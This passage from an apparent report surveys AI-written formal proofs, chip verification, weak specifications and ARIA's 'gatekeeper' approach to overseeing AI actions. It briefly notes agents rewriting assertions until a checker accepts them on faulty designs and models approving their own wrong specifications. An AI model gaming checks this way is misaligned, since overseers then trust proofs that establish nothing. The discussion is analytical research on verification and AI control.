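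The 2026 projects support the claim that proofs have become much easier to produce. They provide less evidence about adoption, since researchers ran nearly all of them, and several practical objections remain.

**Proofs need upkeep.** Any change to xv6's source code changes the compiled program and breaks proofs. An agent repaired them within several hours each time, which is quick for a kernel that rarely changes. But if each of Anthropic's 30,000 changes on a peak day took three hours to re-prove, the company would need 3,750 agents working around the clock. Good structure limits how many proofs break. Ebner had the C compiler treat each of the engine's code generators separately, so changing one left the machine code and proofs of the others intact. Changes to specifications take longer because they affect many files, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were much better at writing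 new proofs than at reorganising old ones.

**Verification tools are often incompatible.** Real systems mix languages, but Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* reports that researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C alone. A proof that uses one definition can rarely be reused in a proof that uses another, which undermines de Moura's plan for combining components. Many tools also support only part of a language. AEGIS, for example, had to leave out Rust programs with hash tables or closures. The xv6 and SafeJIT projects verified machine code, which works for any source language, but the proofs break whenever the compiler produces different instructions.

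**Concurrency is still difficult.** The xv6 proof covers several cores running at once, so AI can write proofs about concurrent code. But the researchers had to decide which part of the program owned which data, because agents did this badly. Benchmarks provide little evidence about this problem. Vero contains almost no concurrent code, and Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists concurrency among the things future benchmarks should measure.

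**The successes may be unrepresentative.** Experts chose these projects and guided the agents, and compilers and kernels have clearer specifications than most business software. The verified systems are also small; xv6 has 6,657 lines, a fifteenth as many as Anthropic's unverified compiler. Galois warns that models may also be repeating proofs from their training data. EasyProver scored 99.5% on NTP4VC but 52.7% on AEGIS, whose statements were new. That drop is consistent with memorization, but the AEGIS tasks were also much harder.

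## Formal verification of AI-written chip designs

The verified kernel and compilers in the previous section are exceptions in software. Chip companies use formal verification more routinely, largely because their mistakes cost more. To fix a logic error in a finished chip, the company has to change the RTL, redo part of the layout, buy new masks and manufacture the chip again, which engineers call a respin. Sometimes firmware can work around the error instead, often by switching off a feature. Even before manufacture, a late design change is expensive because it undoes layout work and may introduce new bugs.

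### Simulation, equivalence checking and property checking

Simulation runs the design on chosen or random inputs and compares its behaviour with the expected results. It is still the dominant verification method, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). Engineers track which parts of the design the tests have exercised, but full coverage does not mean the design is correct.

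Equivalence checking proves that two circuits always produce the same outputs. Engineers use it after a synthesis tool has turned RTL into gates, or after someone has rewritten a block to make it faster. The older version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one, but the check won't catch mistakes in the older version. If both versions have the same registers, the checker can compare the logic between registers piece by piece, without unrolling the circuit over many clock cycles.

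Property checking uses model checkers to prove that a circuit always behaves in some stated way. Engineers usually write the properties as SystemVerilog assertions, such as this one:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> ##[1:3] ack);
```

Whenever `req` is on at a clock tick, `ack` must be on one, two or three ticks later. A simulator can check this rule only for the runs it performs, while a model checker can prove it for every possible run.

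### What the industry surveys report

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells verification software. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production (first-silicon success), down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the main findings, reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule.

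The survey had 604 participants, and 320 of them worked on custom chips, so 5% of that group is about 16 people. Many participants design processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives a success rate of 24% for 2022, but the organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so that figure is not directly comparable.

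Siemens also has a commercial interest in the subject. In 2024 it wrote the survey questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson ran the survey, according to Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). But Siemens does not blame the decline on any single cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for respins, alongside firmware, power, clocking and security problems, so better proofs of the logic would prevent only some respins.

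### Comparing two multipliers with a SAT solver

Multipliers are a standard test of equivalence checking because there are many ways to build them. Each multiplier computes partial products, one for every pair of input bits, and then adds them up. A simple array multiplier adds them row by row. A Wallace tree adds groups of three rows in parallel, which is faster but harder to follow. An engineer might want to prove that the Wallace tree gives the same result as the array multiplier for every input.

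The usual way to check that two multipliers are equivalent is to build a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares their outputs. A SAT solver then searches for an input on which any pair of corresponding output bits differs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists and the multipliers are equivalent. For two 64-bit multipliers, the formula has roughly 140,000 clauses, about as many as a bubble sort formula that CBMC checked in a fraction of a second.

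SAT solvers nevertheless get stuck on much smaller multipliers. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) reports that in 2016 Armin Biere put the limit for proving x × y = y × x from the clauses alone at 16 bits. Newer solvers have barely helped. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) reports that Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat on multiplier benchmarks from the 2025 SAT Competition.

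The two circuits are hard to compare because they add the partial products in different orders, so few of their internal signals match. The solver has to prove that the order of addition doesn't matter, and resolution handles counting arguments poorly, as the pigeonhole formulas showed.

*Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) measured a task related to equivalence checking, in which a solver must find the factors of a product using a multiplier circuit. The median time doubled with each added bit and reached about 10,000 seconds for 27-bit factors. If equivalence checking grew at the same rate from the same starting point, 64 bits would take 2³⁷ times as long, or about 44 million years. A thousand times more computing power would add only 10 bits. Equivalence checking may scale differently, because factoring is a search for a solution rather than a proof.

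Liew has proved that, for standard multiplier designs, any resolution proof that (x × y) × z = x × (y × z) needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with a power of the bit width n. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the main ideas. The result does not cover miters that compare two multipliers, and its constants are too weak to rule out short proofs at 64 bits. For x × y = y × x, proofs of about n⁶ log n steps exist, but at 64 bits that is about 400 billion steps even if the hidden constant is 1.

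### How algebra removes the explosion

Algebraic methods avoid the search by treating each gate as an equation between numbers. If x and y are 0 or 1, "x and y" is the product xy, and "exactly one of x and y" is x + y − 2xy. A half adder, which adds two bits, computes both:

```
carry = xy
sum   = x + y − 2xy
```

Since the carry is worth twice as much as the sum bit, the half adder's total output is 2·carry + sum = 2xy + x + y − 2xy = x + y. The products cancel, so the tool can replace the half adder with a plain sum.

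A 2-bit multiplier shows the whole method. Its inputs are a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, and its outputs are s₃s₂s₁s₀. One half adder adds a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, giving s₁ and a carry c. Another adds c and a₁b₁, giving s₂ and s₃. The tool starts from the value of the output and works back to the inputs:

```
8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀
  = 4(c + a₁b₁) + 2s₁ + s₀              second half adder
  = 2(2c + s₁) + 4a₁b₁ + s₀
  = 2(a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) + 4a₁b₁ + a₀b₀       first half adder
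  = (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)
```

The last line is the product of the two inputs, so the multiplier is correct. The tool did not consider individual inputs or make guesses. A 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, but the final expression has 4,096 partial products.

By 2017, researchers had used this approach to verify 64-bit multipliers in less than ten minutes and 128-bit ones in less than two hours. If the actual times were close to those limits, doubling the width multiplied the time by about 12. If the time had doubled with each added bit, it would have grown by a factor of 2⁶⁴.

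Algebraic methods can also produce expressions that are too large to handle. The cancellation works only if the tool can find each sum next to its carry. Many fast multipliers finish with a carry-lookahead adder, which computes carries directly from many earlier bits, so the polynomial expands before its terms can cancel. The exclusive-or of 20 bits has over a million terms when written as a polynomial.

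*Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) combines SAT solving with algebra to verify multipliers. One of its tools, AMulet2, replaces the multiplier's complicated final adder with a simple one, uses a SAT solver to prove the two adders equivalent, and verifies the rest by algebra. The other, TalisMan2, guesses simple equations such as 2·carry + sum = x + y + z and uses the SAT solver to prove each one. Proofs needed between 62 and 16,997 such equations. SAT solvers handle both tasks well because neither requires reasoning about a whole multiplier.

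Both tools verified all 192 designs in a standard set of 64-bit multipliers, and Lean checked each result in under seven minutes. Earlier tools produced separate certificates for the algebra and the SAT part, and both certificates could be valid even if the SAT solver had compared the wrong pair of circuits. The new Lean theorem states that the circuit in the original file multiplies correctly. Its proof uses `native_decide`, so it relies on the Lean compiler being correct. Checking everything in Lean's kernel was impractical because even a 2-bit multiplier took more than 40 GB of memory.

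Synthesis tools cause another problem when they merge gates from neighbouring adders, which hides the sums and carries. *BoolE* (2025) describes a tool that rewrites the circuit to recover them. The tool made verification of one optimised 24-bit multiplier 2,825 times faster and made it possible to verify optimised multipliers of up to 128 bits. The method in *ReVEAL* (2025) instead infers the multiplier's probable structure and compares the multiplier with a verified template of the same structure, which gives the SAT solver many matching signals. In industry, verifying arithmetic circuits still takes a lot of manual work, according to *Split-BDD Multiplier Verification Benchmarks* (Biere, Konrad and colleagues, 2025).

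### Matching whole words instead of bits

ReVEAL's comparison uses SAT sweeping, which breaks a large equivalence proof into small ones. The tool simulates both circuits on random inputs and looks for pairs of internal signals whose values always match. Starting near the circuits' inputs, it uses a SAT solver to try to prove that each pair is equal. If the proof succeeds, the tool merges the two signals, which makes later comparisons easier. If the proof fails, the counterexample becomes another simulation input and may rule out other false matches.

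Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SMT-Sweep*, apply the same idea to whole machine words. A 64-bit addition is then one item to match instead of hundreds of gates, and the solver can use rules about addition before it resorts to bits. The tool also compares constant tables in memory directly, entry by entry. These are some of the times:

| Task | Bit-level sweeping (ABC) | SMT solver alone (Bitwuzla) | SMT-Sweep |
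|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of AES encryption, one pipelined | 58 s | over 3,600 s | 7.6 s |
| 64-bit multiplication unit and a reference | 6.8 s | over 3,600 s | 0.16 s |
| Two differently built 10-bit multipliers | 1,498 s | 225 s | 2.0 s |
| Property of a serial interface, 8 steps | 1,259 s | 59 s | 50 s |
| Property of a processor's add instruction, 11 steps | over 3,600 s | 490 s | 252 s |

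Over all 11 tasks, SMT-Sweep was on average 44 times faster than ABC and 69 times faster than Bitwuzla (geometric means). The mean speedup over Bitwuzla was at least 1,200 times on the six equivalence checks but only about 2.2 times on the five property checks. Property checks offer less to merge because a design and a property usually have less in common than two designs for the same function, which contain many equal intermediate values.

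### Processors written by agents

AI agents now write RTL for complete processors, but their developers mostly report tests. The Design Conductor agent from the first section compared its processor with Spike, a software model of the RISC-V instruction set, after every register write. In one test, the processor jumped to a new address but still executed an instruction it had already fetched from the old path. Krishna and colleagues describe how the agent found the cause in the simulation record and fixed it. A test can expose this bug only if the test program contains a suitable jump. A model checker could check for all programs at once that an instruction fetched from the wrong path never writes to a register.

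The newer version of the agent also built an AES encryption core and tested it on the official examples and about 100,000 random inputs. With a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of data, the core has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs. SMT-Sweep proved a pipelined AES design equivalent to a simple one in under eight seconds, which suggests that a proof could be practical here too, although the agent's core has a different structure. For the larger language-model accelerator, Krishna and colleagues wanted to test samples of around 32,000 tokens but had too few simulation servers to go beyond 64.

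*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which a person set the goals and approved the work, while agents wrote and optimised the RTL. The agents produced 29 candidate designs, simulated 27, implemented six on a reprogrammable chip, and ran two on a physical board. These numbers count the candidates that reached each stage, not those that a formal tool proved correct.

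Equivalence checking would suit agents that optimise RTL. Krishna and colleagues report that restructuring a deep pipeline is routine for their agent but laborious and error-prone for people. If a tool could prove every new version equivalent to the last, the agent could try hundreds of variants without anyone writing a new specification. Changing the number of pipeline stages makes the proof harder, because the two designs' registers no longer match and the checker has to unroll both designs.

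### Assertions that pass but miss the bugs

Agents can also write the properties. NVIDIA's 2024 benchmark, FVEval, set a fairly easy version of this task. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) explains that models translated short English descriptions into assertions one at a time. FVEval's designs average 73 lines. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 83 complete designs averaging 2,888 lines, and the model must decide what to check.

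The model receives only a written specification. JasperGold, a commercial model checker, then tries to prove each assertion on a correct version of the design. Finally, the researchers run the proven assertions on 20 faulty versions, each with one small error such as a swapped connection or a wrong constant. The average results for a single run per design were:

| Model | Valid assertions | Proved | Share proved | Faulty versions caught |
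|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 22 | 73% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 21 | 55% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 13 | 65% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 | 13 | 59% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 18 | 8 | 44% | 6.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 5 | 38% | 5.1% |

The best set of assertions caught only about two of the 20 faulty versions. Combining the assertions from three runs raised the best result to 18.5%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

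A proven assertion can still miss a bug if it is too weak. For a queue, "never full and empty at the same time" is easy to prove, but it remains true even if the queue returns its entries in the wrong order. The coverage figures also suggest that Claude's assertions were weak. In an average design, they were connected to 66% of the logic, but the proofs depended on only 23% of it.

Wu and colleagues also gave Claude a faulty version of the RTL along with the specification. This helped on some designs, including a small encryption core, but made bug detection much worse on larger ones, such as a processor. They suggest that the model sometimes followed the faulty code instead of the specification. Similarly, an agent that keeps rewriting an assertion until JasperGold accepts it on a faulty design may end up with an assertion that describes the bug. Holding back a set of faulty designs, as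 AssertLLM2 does, helps test whether the assertions are strong enough.

Many verification teams already use some form of AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI. The most common uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage.

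### Where chips are ahead of software, and where they are behind

Chips have an advantage over software in theory, because a circuit has a fixed number of registers and so a finite number of states. A model checker with enough time and memory could prove or refute any safety property of a circuit. No algorithm can do this for all programs modelled with unbounded integers or lists. Chip designers also have a common assertion language, and processor designers have detailed instruction-set models to compare their designs against.

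Chip companies also have far more money for verification than software teams do. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes more than half of total spending, which would put it at over $200 million for a leading-edge chip. Using a few thousand extra processor cores, or running an AI agent for weeks, would add little to such a budget. Even so, SemiWiki reports that only 35% of designs used formal property checking in 2022.

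A chip has a finite number of states, but there can be far too many to explore. A thousand one-bit registers have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and a large chip has millions of registers plus its memories. A bounded search of a few hundred clock cycles ends long before an operating system has started. AI accelerators are especially hard for bit-level model checkers such as rIC3 because they contain so much arithmetic and so many memory arrays.

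Closed tools make it harder to use agents at scale. Wu and colleagues used JasperGold for property checking and Conformal for equivalence checking, both commercial Cadence tools. Outsiders cannot inspect such tools' code, and running many copies in parallel usually requires many licences. By contrast, anyone with Lean can recheck the multiplier proofs.

Properties of the whole system are the hardest to verify. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product can fail even though its formal properties pass and its software boots in emulation. For example, a memory controller may be correct as long as its clock keeps running, and the power-management firmware may be correct as long as no transfer is in progress when the firmware stops the clock. If neither team has written down the other's assumption, both proofs can succeed and the chip can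 still lose data.

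## Specifications and the limits of what is proved

Both proofs in the last example depended on assumptions that nobody had written down. Every proof covers only the stated requirements, and only if the system behaves as the model assumes. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, missing requirements and false assumptions are likely to cause a growing share of the remaining bugs.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

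Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting function like this:

```
out = sort(a)
ensures: out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever 0 ≤ i < j < len(out)
```

A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so a verifier accepts the program immediately. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, and the obvious repairs also leave gaps. For the input 3, 1, 3:

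| Besides a sorted output, the specification requires | Wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The empty list |
| The same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same length and the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value exactly as often as in the input | None |

The last version of the specification allows only 1, 3, 3. But it sets no time limit, so a program could try every possible arrangement, and a list of 20 different numbers has 2.4 quintillion of them. It also leaves open whether customer orders with the same price keep their original sequence when a list is sorted by price.

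Experts make the same mistake. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test exposed the flaw, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" in one line fixed it.

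Intent formalization is Lahiri's term for turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Sometimes the request is ambiguous. For example, "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Each reading has a precise specification and a provably correct program, and only the user can decide which reading is right.

### Specifications that exclude too much

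A specification can also be too strong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of an AI-written specification for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. Its precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+". Its postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a method that always returned "A" would pass. The verifier accepted the original method against this specification.

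In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and exclude every input. If a proof assumes that a buffer holds at most 10 bytes and also more than 10, any conclusion follows, so any program passes. Such a proof is called vacuous. A tool can test for this by trying to prove something false, such as 0 = 1, from the same assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory and the original proof doesn't establish anything about the program.

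*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) used vacuity detection and other checks on a C library that Amazon had already verified. These checks uncovered several errors in the specifications, some of them years old. In response to one report, Amazon audited the library and related code and found many similar problems. The usual sanity check, measuring how much code each proof exercised, had not reliably caught these errors.

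### Bugs in verified systems

Bugs in verified systems tend to appear just outside what was proved. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the known bugs in CompCert, the C compiler discussed in the section on AI-written proofs. None was in a verified part, and most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions and which the proof assumes to be correct.

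The AI-built compression library lean-zip, whose main theorem appeared in the first section, shows the same pattern. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the library with 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the unverified archive parser and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, the same kind of error as in the midpoint function.

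Verification also assumes that the proof checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof appear checked. For hardware, *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) points out that a chip with verified logic works only if it is manufactured and installed correctly and receives the right power and data.

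*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a language for high-reliability systems. The tools proved all 49,280 obligations, but for most modules these covered only crashes and similar run-time errors. One encoder worked only for the smallest of several security levels. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, an agent swapped two inputs when deriving the encryption keys. The initial handshake did not depend on those keys, so it succeeded, and the error appeared only when an independent SSH program could not exchange the first encrypted message. Further proving could not have exposed the error because no obligation covered the order of the inputs.

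Sometimes the specification is wrong even though the code is right. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) examines a library by Cryspen, which the post calls CE Labs, that implements ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. One step of the standard multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. The correct way to do this is to add half the divisor before dividing, then round down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in a different formula. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

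The program used the correct formula, so trying to finish the proof would have exposed the mismatch. But the build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs, even though the documentation listed them as verified. The two companies were in a public dispute at the time, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in this library and a related one, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but reports that the two projects differ considerably in how well they document what is proved and whether they run the proofs automatically. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes gaps between Cryspen's Rust code and the translated version that the proofs cover.

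*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives Cryspen's view, and the Symbolic Software post was a response to it. Bhargavan stresses that verified libraries still need testing and review, and cites the record of an older library, HACL*. Over nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified supporting code, which has about 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

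This record is evidence that verification works where people apply it, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) notes that any successful attack on a proved system has to contradict one of the proof's assumptions. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) turns this into a procedure of attacking the verified system, adding to the model whatever the attack exposed, then fixing the system and proving it again. AI agents could repeat this procedure continuously, but it finds only the false assumptions that some attack exposes.

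### How often AI models get specifications wrong

The most informative measurement is *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on writing specifications instead of programs for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. It compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete inputs and outputs, then ran that program on test cases that included "hacks", inputs contestants wrote to break each other's solutions. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid case and rejected every invalid one.

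| Model | Accepts all valid cases | Also rejects all invalid cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 29.1% | 25.5% |

The difference between the columns consists of specifications that are too weak. These are the dangerous kind because a verifier could certify a wrong program against them. Models often wrote wrong specifications even for problems they could solve. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification for 187 problems, but it wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

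Lower scores elsewhere are partly due to how they were measured. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Rocq specifications by having a model prove that each one accepts known correct outputs. The best model's specifications passed for only 28% of 164 simple problems. But specifications written and reviewed by experts passed the same kind of test for only 30%, so the model doing the proving caused much of the failure. Another common cause of failure was invalid Rocq syntax, which is harmless because the checker rejects it.

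A high verification rate can mean very little if the specifications leave out what the programs should do. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that generates Python programs via Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a standard benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as termination. The example in the system's prompt also lacked a postcondition, which may explain the omissions, but the experiment did not separate the prompt's effect from that of the model or other parts of the system.

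Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or from faulty tests. Of the 1,316 programs on the second benchmark that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 also passed a direct check of their preconditions and postconditions. A correct program can therefore have a specification that an incorrect program would also satisfy.

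Real software is harder to specify than contest problems. *SWE-Proof* (2026) had agents fix reported issues in existing projects, using either a correct specification they were given or one they wrote themselves. Requiring agents to prove their code against their own specification lowered their scores by at most 1.6 percentage points, while giving them the correct one helped substantially, so the bottleneck was writing the specification. *Specula* (2026) reports a related problem with AI-written models of large systems, which often include execution paths that do not exist in the code, simplify concurrency too much, or reproduce the textbook version of a protocol that the real system deliberately changed.

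### Detecting weak specifications

As with the faulty chip designs in the previous section, a mutation-testing tool changes a program slightly and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak to detect the change. *MutDafny* (2025) made 118,458 such changes to 794 Dafny programs. On average, a program's specifications detected 82% of the changes made to it. Of the 30,459 changes that went undetected, 11,035 were in methods that had a postcondition. Some undetected changes are harmless because they leave the program's behaviour the same, and identifying these takes further work.

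Another method changes the output rather than the program. For the sorting function, a tool could check whether the specification rejects 1, 1, 3 as the result for 3, 1, 3. This works before any program exists, as long as someone supplies a few correct examples. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write stronger specifications by rewarding them for the share of wrong outputs their specifications reject. However, it takes the correct outputs from an existing implementation, so it would treat a bug there as intended behaviour.

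A second opinion from a model is easier to get but less reliable. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong. Those 49 are 8% of all 581 tasks. At that rate, a company producing 30,000 specifications a day would accept about 2,500 wrong ones. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) proposes having a model work out the expected conditions from the written requirement alone before it looks at the code. This should make the model less likely to write a specification that describes the code's bugs.

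Concrete examples also make it easier to consult the user. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means the result should not repeat elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The problems were small, and generating enough different candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

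### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to specify the effects of AI systems on the physical world, where correct behavior is much harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the actions meet the specification or the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

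For a power grid, the world model could contain the physics of the lines and a range of possible demand. The specification could limit the chance of overloading any line to one in a million per day. An AI system, however complicated, would propose a switching plan, and a "gatekeeper" would block any plan without a valid proof.

Critics doubt that this can work for the most serious risks. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only as far as the model behind them is accurate. Nobody has a model of human biology detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and even a perfect model would need measurements of its starting conditions that nobody can make.

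Harm is also hard to define. The British research agency ARIA, which funds work in this area, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. But if a controller already runs the grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and almost any action would look safe by comparison. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable, and they cannot settle that with mathematics.

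Ammann's thesis for ARIA partly addresses these limits. A model can include ranges of probabilities where exact values are unknown. While the system runs, a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two don't match. The people affected can help decide which risks are acceptable. The thesis cites an American defence programme as evidence that proofs can help in physical systems. In that programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security experts, even in a manned helicopter.

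These replies are fairly convincing for a power grid, which has well-understood physics, constant measurements and a safe fallback. They are much weaker for a system that gives medical advice or designs organisms, because the harm may be irreversible by the time observations differ from the model. The helicopter programme also verified only software components, which is much easier than proving that an AI system's actions are harmless.

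A proof that code is correct does not show how a trained neural network will behave. Engineers could prove that the program running a language model multiplies every matrix correctly without knowing whether the model gives dangerous advice, since that depends on billions of learned numbers. Tools that verify networks directly mostly handle thousands to millions of parameters (one competition benchmark has about 138 million) and prove narrow properties, such as that no tiny change to a given image alters its label. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking each proposed action instead of the network, so its guarantees depend heavily on the world model.

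### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop the gatekeeper. The programme planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. It set aside £18 million to train specialised AI models for the task.

It dropped that part in November 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the required abilities. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding. The £18 million went to open-source tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

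The 2026 thesis gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. For the first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Under the new thesis, AI agents will write and check the proofs. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people's job becomes to audit these. ARIA is funding tools that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team could oversee a much larger fleet of agents.

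### How much people can audit

The length of a specification gives a rough idea of the work. For two operating-system kernels, the figures are:

| Kernel | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | 4,900 lines | 200,000 lines |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | About 4,600 lines | 1.6 million lines |

At 100 lines an hour, a careful expert would need 46 hours to read the xv6 specification, 67 to read the code, and 16,000, or about eight working years, to read the proof. Reading the specification therefore takes only about a third less time than reviewing the code, although it gives the reviewer far stronger assurance.

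Other specifications are much shorter than the code. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that AI agents contributed about 653 merged changes to lean-zip, whose main theorem is four lines long. The theorem requires that decompressing the compressed data return the original, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Other proofs or tests have to establish that the output is small and in the right format.

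ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a similar case, part of a decompressor for the Zstandard format. Several AI models could each prove a theorem about its decoding table in about 20 minutes. The theorem establishes that the table has the right size, the right number of entries for each symbol, and valid, unambiguous transitions between entries. But the standard also prescribes the order of the entries, so a table with the same entries in a different order would satisfy the theorem and still decode files wrongly. The three sample tables in the standard, kept as ordinary tests, would expose that mistake.

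If each of the company's 30,000 daily changes in the first section's cost model came with ten new lines of specification, people would have to read 300,000 lines a day. At 100 lines an hour, that would take 375 full-time reviewers. If only one change in 20 altered a specification, and the rest merely made code faster or tidier under an existing one, 19 reviewers would be enough. The reviewing load would then depend on how often requirements change rather than on how much code the agents write. Someone would still have to notice when an apparent tidy-up breaks an unwritten assumption.
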